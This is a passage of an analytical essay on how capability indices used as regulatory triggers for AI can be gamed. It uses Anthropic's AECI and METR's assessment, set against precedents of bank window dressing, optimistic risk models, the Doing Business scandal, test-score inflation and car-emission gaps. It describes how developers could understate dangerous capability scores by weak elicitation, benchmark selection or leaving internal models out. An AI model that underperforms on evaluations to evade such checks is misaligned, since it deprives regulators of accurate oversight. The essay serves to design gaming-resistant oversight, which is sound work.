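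These interests can conflict, though. According to *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a series of comments that began in 2024, OpenAI's progress on the ECI roughly doubled in speed in 2024, and Anthropic's did the same in late 2025. Anthropic is now improving faster and holds the record, so a limit on the public index would probably constrain it first. OpenAI gave competitors a clearer view of its position by publishing its losses. Its steep recent curve is good publicity for its pretraining, but would also bring it quickly towards a limit of 0.7. We don't know which company a loss limit would stop first, because the companies haven't published their losses on the same text.

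## What happens when a developer computes its own index?

The best-documented case is Anthropic's AECI, an index meant to detect whether AI had begun to speed up AI development. In 2026, defensible ways of analysing it gave results on both sides of the company's own threshold. Anthropic introduced the index in April 2026 in the system card for Claude Mythos Preview. A system card is the report on tests and risks that a company publishes with a new model.

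### From scores to a slope ratio

Anthropic started from Epoch's published method and added its own test results. At launch, the AECI drew on about 300 models, most of them from Epoch's public data, and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. Few models and benchmarks link the two sets of data, so Anthropic warns against comparing AECI scores directly with public ECI scores. The two indices agreed closely on the OpenAI models discussed earlier, but most results for those models presumably come from public tests, so the agreement is weak evidence about how the internal tests affect Claude's scores.

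The alarm depends on the trend in the scores. Anthropic takes each model's best result across its settings, drops any model that didn't beat all the earlier ones, and fits a line with one bend to the rest. If the bend is at time T, then

AECI = A + b₁(t − T) before T

AECI = A + b₂(t − T) after T

slope ratio = b₂ / b₁

A ratio of 1 means steady progress, and a ratio of 2 means progress has doubled in speed. Anthropic tried placing the bend at each of the three models before Mythos Preview and got ratios from 1.86 to 4.3.

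Some simple arithmetic shows why the range is so wide. In the system card for Claude Opus 4.7, Anthropic put the older trend at about 13.6 points a year, based on eight models up to Opus 4.6. Mythos Preview stood 5.8 points above that line, which is about five months of progress. If the bend is at a model on the old line, Y years before Mythos Preview, and no other model comes in between, the ratio is

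1 + 5.8 / (13.6 × Y)

That gives a ratio of 3.6 if the bend is two months back, 2.3 at four months and 1.6 at eight. The real fits include more models and won't match these figures exactly, but when a single model is ahead of the trend, their ratio also depends heavily on where the analyst puts the bend.

Opus 4.7 was only about 1.0 point above the old line, which is less than four weeks of progress and within the margin of error. It had no direct effect on the ratio, because it scored lower than Mythos Preview and was therefore left out of the fit. So a model that returns to the old trend doesn't cancel an alarm.

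Moving the bend forward with each release could also hide a lasting change. Suppose a company improves by 14 points a year for two years and then by 28 points a year for two more. If the bend is at the real change, the ratio is 2. If the bend is a year later, the first line covers two slow years and one fast one, averaging about 19 points a year. The ratio then falls to 1.5, even though the company is still improving twice as fast as it used to.

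### What a high ratio leads to

A high slope ratio has no automatic consequence. Anthropic uses the measure mainly to rule out a problem. If general capabilities aren't improving faster, AI can't be speeding them up. If they are improving faster, the company investigates why. A wrongly low reading is therefore worse than a wrongly high one, because the company won't look further.

The formal threshold is in Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, summarises the version in force since July 2026. Anthropic crosses the threshold if it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to AI research, and AI automation is a plausible cause. Since the policy no longer contains commitments to pause, crossing the threshold presumably means more explanation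 and safeguards, but no automatic halt.

The second condition gives a developer a way to stay below the threshold without changing a score, by attributing the acceleration to something else. In April, Anthropic concluded that AI had not doubled the company's pace. Its most direct evidence came from interviews in which the people behind the recent gains said AI had not helped them significantly. Anthropic concedes that this is also the evidence it can least support in public, because the details are sensitive. It also followed up early reports that Mythos Preview had made major research contributions on its own, and found that the contributions were smaller than first thought, or different in kind.

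Anthropic also argued that a rise leading up to Mythos Preview could only reflect help from earlier models, so it wouldn't show that Mythos Preview itself was speeding up research. That is correct, but the same is true of every new model, so an alarm based on past scores can only warn about models that staff are already using.

The remaining argument was about productivity. Technical staff estimated that Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive as they would be without AI. Anthropic calculated that this would not double overall progress, because experiments also need computing power, and that doubling it would take an uplift roughly ten times as large, which implies a figure of around 40. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* doubts that even the fourfold figure is right, if it means that AI is as useful as having all staff work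 four times as fast.

Cotra gets a much lower requirement than 40. Suppose capability grows at rate s through better methods and at rate c through more training compute. To double s + c while c stays the same, s has to rise to 2s + c, which is 2 + c/s times the old rate. Cotra puts this multiple at 2.5 to 3 on reasonable assumptions, and uses 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty about the speed-up. In a simple model where researchers' labour and computing for experiments matter equally, progress in methods rises with the square root of labour, so labour would have to become 4 to 9 times as productive (2² to 3²). Cotra raises this to perhaps 10, because good ideas get harder to find as research speeds up. A company that believes the requirement is 40 will keep ruling out AI as the cause long after a company that believes it is 10, even if both have the same index and staff survey.

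In the end, Anthropic relied mainly on its Responsible Scaling Officer's judgement that Mythos Preview wasn't close to replacing its researchers, especially senior ones. It also surveyed 18 people, one of whom thought the model could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer. METR (2026) thought an earlier survey of this kind, which Anthropic used in its February risk report, provided little evidence about overall risk, partly because of its size and framing. METR also found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a no. It still agreed that the risk was very low, based on other evidence.

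### How the choice of tests can decide the result

Mythos Preview looked much less unusual on public data. Epoch had not yet published a score for it, but according to Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, outside estimates put it on the existing trend of the public ECI. By contrast, Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* described the same release as a jump worth at least half a year of normal progress.

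Both could be right, because the trend on the public index comes from the best models of all developers, and a company slightly behind that trend could make a large jump and only catch up to it. The two indices also contain different tests. Epoch AI later combined about fifteen hacking benchmarks into a separate index and found that Mythos Preview was a major advance at building exploits, the programs that turn a software flaw into an attack. The model would score higher on an index with many such tests than on one with few.

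Suppose an index rose 13.6 points a year until four months ago, and an alarm sounds when the ratio of the growth rate since then to the earlier rate reaches 2. A new model is exactly on the old trend in one group of tests and 8 points above it in another. If the two groups have equal weight, the model is 4 points above the trend and the ratio is 1.88, so the alarm doesn't sound. If the second group has 60% of the weight, the model is 4.8 points above the trend and the ratio is 2.06, so it does. A developer could arrive at either weighting in good faith. For example, a team that had spent the year working on programming might have written more programming tests.

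Anthropic calls benchmark selection its greatest uncertainty. It used the tests it already tracked internally, which it acknowledges is a form of selection. Most of them were also too easy for Mythos Preview, so the model's position on the index depended mostly on a few hard tests. The published error bars come from fitting the index 100 times, each time to a random 80% of the benchmarks. They show how much the result varies with which benchmarks in the collection are used, but not whether the collection as a whole is skewed, because a random 80% of a collection full of programming tests is also full of them. Anthropic did a more relevant check by removing whole families of benchmarks, and reports that the slope ratio was relatively stable.

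A company also uses its internal tests to decide which training methods to keep. Its models may therefore improve faster on those tests than on anything else, which would raise the slope ratio without a matching change in capability. This is at most upward gaming, and may just be ordinary engineering. The company could also lower the ratio by retiring the tests on which its newest model did best, and give reasons that sounded just as ordinary.

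### How often the alarm would be wrong

The alarm detects real accelerations quickly but also often sounds when there are none. In the simulations by Ho and colleagues, a similar method detected a doubling of pace within two to three months when all models sped up and the noise was moderate. It took longer when only a quarter of the models sped up or the data were noisier. In simulations with no acceleration, it raised an alarm 38% of the time on average, ranging from 14% to 54% depending on the noise and the period covered.

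That rate would make most alarms false if real accelerations are rare. Suppose a regulator checks 1,000 periods, the speed of progress doubles in 100 of them, and the alarm catches 90 of those. It would also sound in 342 of the other 900 periods, so only about one alarm in five would be real. Ho and colleagues recommend using the method to flag cases for investigation, together with other evidence. A developer could truthfully cite the 38% to dismiss an inconvenient alarm.

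The method can also miss a real change. When Ho and colleagues applied it to the actual history of leading models, it found that progress sped up in April 2024, from 0.352 to 0.689 units a year. This 1.95-fold increase was just below their threshold of 2, so the method didn't flag it. Epoch AI describes the same change as an acceleration of about 90% and connects it with the rise of reasoning models. Progress on METR's measure of task length sped up by 40% later the same year.

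Another weakness of the AECI is that it follows only one company, Anthropic, so its trend line is based on a handful of models. Anthropic argues that the old trend was steady enough for a real departure to show. It also checked whether every new model had looked like a break from the trend at the time, by refitting the index at each past release date using only the data available then.

### METR's assessment

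The most thorough outside check is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on it for eleven weeks and interviewed about fifteen Anthropic employees. They saw benchmark scores for unreleased models and internal data on training. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) reports that they neither asked for nor received access to the models themselves.

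Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks, though they would not have been surprised by a figure of 1.3 or 3. The AECI was the main evidence they could publish, and its slope ratio depends on the analysis. Two of the figures below come from other people. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives an earlier estimate from one of Anthropic's system cards, and *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026) redraws METR's graph with different trend lines.

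| Analysis of the AECI data | Slope ratio |
|---|---|
| METR's main analysis, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8 | 1.9 |
| METR, with other assumptions about the difficulty of tasks | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| METR, with models from all developers | 1.4 |
| Earlier estimate without the newest unreleased models (Mowshowitz) | about 1.7 |
| A one-time jump at Mythos Preview, then a steeper trend (dprkay) | 1.63 |

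The interval in the first row covers only uncertainty in the models' scores, not uncertainty about which models to include. METR thought most of the alternatives in the second row fitted the data about equally well. The 1.4 in the third row is harder to interpret. METR suggests Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later rise, or that other developers tune their models more closely to benchmarks.

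Unreleased models matter to the result because they fill in the months after Mythos Preview. Mowshowitz accepts that the public models alone could fit a single jump followed by a return to the old pace, but argues that the internal ones rule this out. Only the company knows which internal models exist and when staff began to use them. If a regulator relied on a ratio like this one, the company could easily lower it by leaving a few strong internal models out of the data.

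METR also guessed that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the explanation, but thought other factors had probably played a large part in late 2025. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) calculates that AI alone contributed a speed-up of about 1.7 times. That falls short of Anthropic's threshold if the policy requires AI to account for the whole doubling. If the pace has to double but AI only has to be a plausible cause, the threshold has probably been reached. Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in the assessment, takes the second view. In the filing for its share sale, Anthropic said that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

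nostalgebraist offers a competing explanation for the rise. OpenAI's speed-up in 2024 came with large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning, and nobody credited it to AI doing the research. Anthropic's speed-up in late 2025 may simply be the same boost, arriving later. METR's doubts about late 2025 leave room for this. It fits less well with the claim that AI is now the main cause, but METR's reasons for that claim are among the material that Anthropic redacted.

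The August risk report shows how much can depend on wording. Anthropic said publicly that AI was making its research significantly faster but had not yet doubled its speed (Benzinga, 2026). It also said it had become less confident of this because its most concrete tests no longer registered further gains. Brinsa describes a private version in which the central estimate was just below 2 and Anthropic thought it "plausible" that the true figure was higher. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the leading indicators in that version, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". Anthropic had considered its estimate more likely too high than too low, so its wording was defensible. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but considered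 it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

### What outsiders can and cannot check

Outsiders can repeat the method on public benchmark scores. They can also test released models on public benchmarks and compare the results with Anthropic's claims. The AECI isn't the only evidence that something changed, since nostalgebraist says that Anthropic's late-2025 acceleration is also visible in the ordinary ECI.

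Outsiders can't recalculate the AECI without the list of internal benchmarks, the scores on them and the fitted difficulties. Even the final values were hard to get at first. AB Statistical Consulting's *Predicting Time Horizon from Anthropic's Internal ECI* took them from a chart because Anthropic had not published them as numbers.

METR saw more, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying that publishing it could help other AI developers move faster. According to Bot Mutiny, the missing material includes important intermediate measures, estimates of progress in training methods, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR could say where a redaction mattered to its conclusions, but it says readers still have to trust its judgement more than would be ideal. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic and its responsible scaling officer, agreed that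 the redactions made the work harder to check, but defended them as commercially necessary.

METR took no payment for the assessment, apart from free use of Anthropic's models. It disclosed that one team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague without that conflict had reviewed this person's work. It also noted that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticised redactions. Midway through the project, before METR had reached a conclusion, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides its computing power between making models more capable and making them safer.

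## What happened when banks and governments were judged by composite scores?

Banks temporarily shrank parts of their business to lower their scores, and some reported less risk than their loans carried. The staff who compiled the best-known ranking of governments altered some of its data under pressure from their managers. The banking cases are the closest precedent for an AI trigger, because a bank just above a threshold wants a lower score, as an AI developer would.

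### The score for systemically important banks

A global systemically important bank (G-SIB) is one whose failure could damage the whole financial system. After the 2008 crisis, the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, which sets international standards for bank regulation, designed a composite index to identify these banks and make them hold more capital. Mehta wants to copy this too, with stricter rules for "systemically important" AI companies. The Basel Committee's *Global systemically important banks* (2024) lists 13 components in five equally weighted categories.

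| Category | Components |
|---|---|
| Size | Total exposures |
| Cross-border activity | Claims on foreigners; liabilities to foreigners |
| Interconnectedness | Lending to other financial firms; borrowing from them; securities issued |
| Substitutability | Assets held for clients; payments; underwriting; trading volume |
| Complexity | Face value of privately agreed derivatives; assets that are hard to value; securities held for trading or sale |

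For each component, the Committee divides the bank's amount by the total for a sample of about 80 large banks. The score is the weighted average of these shares in hundredths of a percent, so a bank with 2% of everything would score 200. A bank that scores 130 or more is a G-SIB and must hold extra capital equal to 1% of its risk-weighted assets (its assets adjusted for risk). This surcharge rises to 1.5% at a score of 230, 2% at 330, 2.5% at 430 and 3.5% at 530. Each of these scores is a trigger, and regulators call the ranges between them buckets.

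The November 2026 list has 29 banks, according to a Chinese news report, 第一财经's *2026全球系统重要性银行名单公布* (2026). JPMorgan Chase is alone in the fourth bucket and the fifth is empty. Two banks changed buckets. BNP Paribas's surcharge will rise to 2% and that of the Japanese bank MUFG will fall to 1%, according to Walker's *BNP Paribas faces G-Sib capital hike as MUFG wins relief* (2026).

### Shrinking at the end of the year

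Most components of the score have depended on a bank's balance sheet on the last day of its financial year. In *Is window dressing by banks systemically important?*, Garcia, Lewrick and Sečnik (2021) count 10 such components among the 12 then in use, and these 10 carried almost 87% of the weight. A bank could therefore lower its score by shrinking its balance sheet for a few days and expanding it again in January, a practice known as window dressing.

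Suppose a bank scores 235 and has 10% of the sample's derivatives. Derivatives have a weight of 6.67% in the score, so they contribute about 67 points. If the bank cuts its derivatives by 12% in December, its share falls to 8.9% and its score to just under 228. Its surcharge then drops from 1.5% to 1%, which lowers its capital requirement by €2.5 billion if it has €500 billion of risk-weighted assets. A competitor that also had 10% and changed nothing would gain almost a point, because the sample's total has shrunk. Naylor (2024) points out that window dressing by a few banks can change the capital requirements of all of them.

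To find out whether banks do this, researchers have estimated scores for every quarter and compared year-end falls at G-SIBs with those at other banks. Behn, Mangiante and colleagues (2018), in *Does the G-SIB framework incentivise window-dressing behaviour?*, did so at the European Central Bank. Garcia and colleagues used a larger set of European banks. Berry, Khan and Rezende (2021), in *How Do Global Systemically Important Banks Lower Capital Surcharges?*, studied American banks with data from the Federal Reserve.

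| Study | Banks and period | Fall in the score at year-end |
|---|---|---|
| Behn and colleagues | 97 in the euro area, including 8 G-SIBs; 2014–2017 | About 14 points at G-SIBs; 2 at banks that don't have to report a score |
| Garcia and colleagues | 166 in the EU; 2014–2020 | Nearly 20 points at G-SIBs; about 5 at banks that don't report |
| Berry and colleagues | 27 in the US, including 8 G-SIBs; 2013–2020 | 4.4% more at G-SIBs than at other banks |

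The American figure is a percentage of a second score that US G-SIBs also calculate. This score replaces the substitutability category with a measure of short-term funding, and in practice it sets their surcharge. On that scale, a bank with a score between 530 and 554 in the first quarter would end the year below 530 and reduce its surcharge from 3% to 2.5%.

The average falls are small compared with a bucket 100 points wide, but some European G-SIBs lowered their scores by more than 70 points. Garcia and colleagues estimate that window dressing let up to 13 EU banks escape stricter treatment in at least one year. Three of them would otherwise have joined the G-SIB list, and ten would have been in a higher bucket. The combined relief was more than €31 billion of capital a year. These estimates are approximate because the researchers couldn't see quarterly figures for banks outside the EU.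 If those banks were also shrinking at year-end, the European banks' shares of the global total would have fallen less than their balance sheets did. Garcia and colleagues tried several assumptions about this, and some G-SIBs moved into a lower bucket even when they assumed widespread window dressing elsewhere.

### Was the surcharge the cause?

Banks have other reasons to shrink in December, such as taxes and contributions to deposit insurance schemes, and their customers also adjust their own accounts at year-end. But several details of the falls are hard to explain without the surcharge.

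Behn and colleagues found larger falls at banks whose score the year before had been within 20 or 30 points of a trigger. Garcia and colleagues found them at G-SIBs with less spare capital. Some G-SIBs also face a national surcharge at least as high as the global one, so a lower global score doesn't reduce their capital requirement. These banks didn't shrink unusually much. In the US, the components the regulator already measured as averages showed no significant drop. In an earlier note, *How Do U.S. Global Systemically Important Banks Lower Their Capital Surcharges?* (2020), Berry and colleagues used data on interest rate derivatives going back to 1996 to separate old seasonal habits from new ones. After the surcharge arrived in 2016, G-SIBs' interest rate swaps fell by an extra 10% or so in the fourth quarter compared with other banks' swaps.

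The Basel Committee commissioned its own study, for which Naylor and two co-authors collected more detailed data from banks. The study attributed around half of the year-end contractions to window dressing, according to FX Markets' *Basel Committee prepares crackdown on bank ‘window dressing’*. But EBF (2026), which represents European banks, argues that the study counts all year-end changes as window dressing and ignores hedge funds reducing their positions and prices rising at year-end. It also says banks can't window-dress derivatives because most are long-term contracts. The trade associations GFMA, IIF and ISDA say the evidence isn't robust.

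EBF's first objection is hard to reconcile with an estimate of one half. Seasonal customers may explain part of the gap between G-SIBs and other banks, since G-SIBs serve more hedge funds, but they don't explain why a bank's distance from a trigger should matter. A bank can reduce the face value of its derivatives before the contracts expire, through a process called compression. A specialist firm collects contracts from many banks, finds those that offset one another, and replaces them with a smaller set that leaves each bank's net position about the same.

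American banks mainly compressed their derivatives. Derivatives were the only component to show a statistically significant drop at year-end, falling about 12% relative to other banks. The earlier model of a developer's costs would predict this, because compression is quick and loses the bank little business. European banks also cut back on repos, which are very short-term loans backed by securities. Ending one repo can lower a bank's size, its links to other financial firms and its cross-border activity at once, much as weak elicitation can lower every component of an AI index.

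Some of this may not be gaming. A bank with fewer redundant contracts is arguably a little less complex, and regulators require some compression anyway. But the bank's market risk hardly changes, and the timing suggests that many banks compress contracts to improve their scores.

### Averaging over the year

In March 2024, the Basel Committee proposed that banks report full-year averages, preferably daily ones, for all components that measure a balance at a point in time, such as loans outstanding. If a bank cuts its derivatives by 12% for the last two weeks of the year, the year-end figure falls by 12%. An average of four quarter-end figures falls by 3%, an average of twelve month-end figures by 1%, and a daily average by less than 0.5%. A bank can still lower its daily average by staying smaller all year, which is what regulators want.

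The Committee also considered exempting components that are hard to value every day, but it warned that banks might then shift their window dressing to those components.

The proposal was due to take effect in January 2027. The Basel Committee discussed the responses in late 2024 and published final amendments against window dressing in October 2026, together with a consultation on the rest of the method (Basel Committee, 2026). This was eight years after Behn and colleagues' article. If an AI regulator took that long to fix a known weakness, the fix would apply to a different generation of models.

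### Capital ratios based on banks' own models

A bank's capital ratio is its capital divided by its risk-weighted assets. Regulators set the risk weights under the standard method. Under rules that the Basel Committee agreed in 2004, large banks could get permission to calculate many of the weights with their own models, using estimates such as the probability that a borrower defaults. If a €100 million loan has a standard weight of 100% and the capital requirement is 8%, the bank needs €8 million of capital. If the bank's own model gives the loan a weight of 50%, it needs only €4 million.

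The best evidence that banks took advantage of this comes from Germany, where banks moved their loan portfolios to the new method in stages. In *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (2022), Markus Behn, Rainer Haselmann and Vikrant Vig compared loans that the same bank held under the two methods at the same time. Loans under the models had lower risk weights but higher default rates, and the models underestimated default rates by about 0.5 to 1 percentage points. The banks also charged higher interest on these loans, which suggests that their lending staff knew about the risk that the regulatory models understated.

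In *Banks' Incentives and Inconsistent Risk Models* (2018), Matthew Plosser and João Santos compared how banks that shared a large loan rated the risk of the same borrower. Banks with less capital tended to report lower risk, which honest disagreement would not explain. Mike Mariathasan and Ouarda Merrouche found a similar pattern across 21 countries in *The manipulation of Basel risk-weights* (2014). Reported risk fell once regulators approved a bank's models, especially at weakly capitalised banks. Berry and colleagues cite seven studies of how banks set these estimates as evidence that banks respond to the incentives in capital rules.

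None of these banks had to change its loans to improve its ratio, so their case resembles a developer testing its own model more closely than window dressing does. Mehta defends the proposed measure of effective compute-at-risk by comparing it to risk-weighted assets, which are also estimates but "have proven operationally useful". They have been useful, but regulators had to limit how far banks could rely on their own estimates.

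The Basel Committee agreed on such a limit, the output floor, in 2017. Once countries have fully phased it in, a bank must use

risk-weighted assets = max(modelled amount, 0.725 × standard amount)

Under the output floor, if a bank's models give €60 billion and the standard method gives €100 billion, the bank has to use €72.5 billion. By October 2025, the floor was in effect in around 80% of the 27 jurisdictions on the Basel Committee.

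The floor caps the benefit of optimistic models at 27.5%, but a bank whose true figure is €90 billion can still gain by reporting €75 billion. The floor also raises the capital requirement for a bank whose loans are unusually safe. That bank may respond by making riskier loans, because it would need no extra capital until the modelled amount reached the floor.

### The World Bank's Doing Business ranking

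The World Bank's Doing Business report, first published in 2003, scored countries on how easy their rules made it to run a company. The 2020 edition ranked 190 economies on ten equally weighted topics, such as starting a business, getting credit and paying taxes. A high rank brought prestige and perhaps investment, so governments wanted to raise their scores, just as AI developers want to raise theirs on leaderboards.

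Some governments made their place in the World Bank's Doing Business ranking an official goal. In 2012, Vladimir Putin ordered that Russia should rise from 120th place to 50th by 2015 and 20th by 2018. It was 28th in the 2020 edition. India rose from 142nd to 63rd in five years. Much of this may have been real reform, but the index covered a narrow part of each economy. It was based on a standard, imaginary company in a country's largest business city, or in two cities if the country had more than 100 million people. India's government could therefore improve its rank by changing procedures in Delhi and Mumbai. *How Business Is Done in the Developing World* (2015), by Mary Hallward-Driemeier and Lant Pritchett, compared the official times for procedures such as getting a construction permit with the times that companies reported in surveys, and found almost no correlation.

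The scandal that ended the index began when World Bank staff reported irregularities in 2020. The Bank paused publication, reviewed the data, and found improper changes affecting China in the 2018 edition and Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Azerbaijan in the 2020 edition. Correcting the data moved China from 78th to 85th and Saudi Arabia from 62nd to 63rd, and left the Emirates' rank the same. Azerbaijan rose from 34th to 28th, because the improper changes had made its data look worse.

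The law firm WilmerHale investigated for the Bank and reported in September 2021. At the time of the 2018 edition, the Bank was asking member countries for more capital, and Chinese officials had repeatedly complained about their ranking. Managers first had staff calculate the effect of changing the method, for example by including Hong Kong's results in China's. Staff eventually changed China's data in three topics, which raised its score by about one point and returned it to the previous year's rank.

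WilmerHale attributed the pressure to aides of the Bank's president and to its chief executive at the time, Kristalina Georgieva, who disputed the finding. Georgieva by then headed the International Monetary Fund, whose board decided that the evidence didn't conclusively show that she had played an improper role. The Bank discontinued Doing Business on the day it published WilmerHale's report. Its replacement, Business Ready, gives separate scores for three areas and no overall ranking.

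China's rank changed without any government needing to manipulate its own data. The index's compilers worked for an organisation that needed something from the country they were scoring. The Bank also sold governments advice on the reforms that the index rewarded. An AI index could have the same problem if its compiler depended on developers for money or for access to unreleased models, or if a government agency had to score its own country's leading company.

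### How far do these cases apply to AI?

The bank scores are direct evidence that companies lower a measured score to avoid a legal consequence. Nobody has yet documented AI developers doing this. Window dressing blurred the boundaries between buckets, but the index remained useful because it still distinguished JPMorgan from small banks.

American regulators also had some luck with the threshold for G-SIB status, which they set at 130. The lowest score of any US G-SIB was more than twice the highest score of any other US bank, so no smaller bank was close enough to the threshold for window dressing to matter. Leading AI models are often only a point or two apart on the ECI, so a trigger would be unlikely to fall in such a wide gap.

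The largest difference between banks and AI developers is how much an auditor can check. A bank's assets must equal its liabilities plus its shareholders' equity, and a loan from one bank to another appears in the accounts of both. To lower its year-end score, a bank has to end real contracts, and its accounts for the next quarter show whether the business came back. The figure it reports is usually accurate for that day. When a developer reports a low score on a biology test, no other number has to change to match it, and the score may be wrong even on the day of the test.

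Risk models are harder to check than balance sheets, but after a few years researchers can compare the estimates with actual loan defaults. A test of whether an AI model could help someone build a weapon can't be checked this way unless an attack takes place. A method like Plosser and Santos's could work better, with several independent teams testing the same AI model.

An output floor for AI would need a crude measure that is at least roughly right. Training compute is the obvious candidate, but it would have understated the capabilities of many of the Claude models released in 2026.

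Researchers also had dozens of banks without a surcharge to compare with the G-SIBs, and quarterly data from before and after the rules changed. Only a handful of frontier AI developers exist, and most would be subject to the same trigger. Nobody has a regular record of how hard each one tried to elicit dangerous abilities before the trigger existed. A regulator that wants to detect gaming later would have to start collecting that record before it announces a threshold.

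## Does an alarm based on disagreement between indicators resist gaming better?

An alarm based on disagreement between indicators resists gaming better if at least one of them is beyond the developer's influence. If the developer can influence all of them, the alarm makes gaming about twice as expensive in the running example but doesn't prevent it. The aim is for a false AI score to conflict with other figures, as a false figure in a bank account already does. Researchers have compared indicators this way for school tests, car emissions and economic growth, and found large gaps in all three.

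### The rule and the cost of getting around it

Suppose the three component scores in the earlier example normally rise and fall together, point for point. A regulator can then predict how far each score should have moved from the average movement of the other two, using the index weights. The alarm sounds if any component misses its prediction by more than a tolerance, τ:

|actual score − predicted score| > τ

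Take the developer that wants to lower the index by 5 points, with weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and cost factors of 1, 1 and 4. Without an alarm, its cheapest option was to lower programming by 7.1 points, mathematics by 4.3 and biology by 0.7. The first two falls predict a fall of about 6.1 points in biology, so the biology score is now 5.4 points too high. If the alarm tolerates no new gap at all, the developer has to lower all three scores by 5 points, which costs

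(1 × 5² + 1 × 5² + 4 × 5²) / 2 = 75

| Alarm | Cheapest falls (programming, mathematics, biology) | Total cost |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.1, 4.3, 0.7 | 35.7 |
| Tolerance of 2 points | 6, 4.4, 3.4 | 50.8 |
| No tolerance | 5, 5, 5 | 75 |

A tolerance of zero isn't practical, because scores that haven't been gamed also scatter around their predictions. With a tolerance of 2 points, the alarm increases the effort needed to game the index by less than half, and a developer with enough at stake would still game it.

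Now suppose an outside laboratory runs the biology test and the developer can't influence the result. If the other two scores fall by more than 2 points on average, the biology score will stand out and the alarm will sound. The largest fall in the index that escapes notice is therefore

(1 − w) × τ = (1 − 0.2) × 2 = 1.6 points

where w is the weight of the independent component. The model that scored 72 against a trigger of 70 could get down to 70.4, however much its developer spent.

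Without the alarm, the outside laboratory does very little to protect the index. In a plain weighted sum, the developer could leave biology alone and take all 5 points from programming and mathematics, which would raise the cost only from 35.7 to 36.8. An honestly measured component protects the index only if a rule compares it with the other components.

The alarm also works well against the most tempting form of gaming, lowering only the biology score. Lowering it by 10 points takes 2 points off the index and opens a gap of 10 points, five times the tolerance. A developer could close the gap by lowering the programming score to match, but it would lose customers. However, a developer that kept biology texts out of its training data could produce the same gap honestly, so the alarm can justify an investigation but not a penalty.

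### State tests and the national assessment

In the 1990s, several American states began to reward or punish schools based on pupils' scores on a state test. The National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP) covers similar subjects, but nobody's pay or graduation depends on it. Trained outsiders give it to a sample of pupils, each of whom answers only some of the questions. Schools wanted high scores, so comparing the two kinds of test can only provide evidence about gaming that raises scores.

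In *What Do Test Scores in Texas Tell Us?*, Klein, Hamilton and colleagues (2000) compared gains on the state test with gains on NAEP in Texas, where rising scores had become known as the "Texas miracle". They measured gains in standard deviations, which reflect how widely pupils' scores spread, so that they could compare different tests. Between 1994 and 1998, fourth-graders' reading on NAEP improved by 0.13 for white pupils and 0.15 for pupils of colour, roughly in line with the whole country. On the state test, the gains ranged from 0.31 to 0.49. The gap between black and white pupils grew on one test and shrank on the other.

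Texas published its test questions after each round, and the next year's questions were much like them. Teachers also gave the test to their own pupils. Klein and colleagues suspected that schools were drilling pupils on the kinds of question in the test, but they couldn't establish the cause. Some of the progress was real, because fourth-grade mathematics scores on NAEP rose much faster in Texas than in the rest of the country, although the gains on the state test were larger still.

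A smaller part of the study is more useful for designing an alarm. About 2,000 fifth-graders in 20 Texas schools took the state's reading and mathematics tests, then took three tests from the researchers a few weeks later. Klein and colleagues compared the schools' average scores.

| Tests compared | Correlation between school averages |
|---|---|
| State reading and state mathematics | 0.85 |
| Outside tests with one another | 0.71 to 0.88 |
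| State tests with outside tests | −0.07 to 0.21 |

School averages on the state's two tests agreed very well with each other but had almost no relation to averages on the outside tests, so an alarm that used only the state tests would not have gone off. The problem appeared only in the school averages, as individual pupils' state and outside scores were still moderately correlated, at 0.42 to 0.53. Klein and colleagues were reluctant to generalise because the schools were all in one part of Texas and didn't represent the state.

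Kentucky had promised teachers money for better results on its test (Education Week, 1998). In RAND's *The Validity of Gains in Scores on the Kentucky Instructional Results Information*, Daniel Koretz and Sheila Barron examined how much of the state's large gains reflected real learning. Klein and colleagues cite it among studies that found inflated scores.

NAEP, an independent national test, didn't settle the argument about Texas. Another team at RAND, the research institute where Klein worked, had recently praised the state's progress on it. Education Next's *RAND versus RAND* describes the two reports as seemingly contradictory. Both used NAEP, but the earlier team adjusted for pupils' backgrounds and compared states with one another, while Klein's team looked at whether gains on the state test also appeared on NAEP.

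### Car emissions in the laboratory and on the road

The law rewards carmakers for a low number, which is the same incentive an AI trigger would create. In 2009, the EU set binding limits on the average carbon dioxide emissions of each company's new cars, as measured in a laboratory. Official emissions then fell by about 3% a year, compared with about 1% before.

*From Laboratory to Road* (Tietge, Díaz and colleagues, 2019) compared the official figures with the fuel that about 1.3 million cars actually used. Most of its authors work for the International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a research organisation. The data came from 15 sources in eight countries, including fuel cards, car magazines and a German website where drivers record their fuel use. Real emissions were about 8% above the official figure for cars from 2001 and 39% above it for cars from 2017. Using the German website's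 data, Tietge and colleagues estimate that official emissions fell by 30% over this period and real emissions by only 10%.

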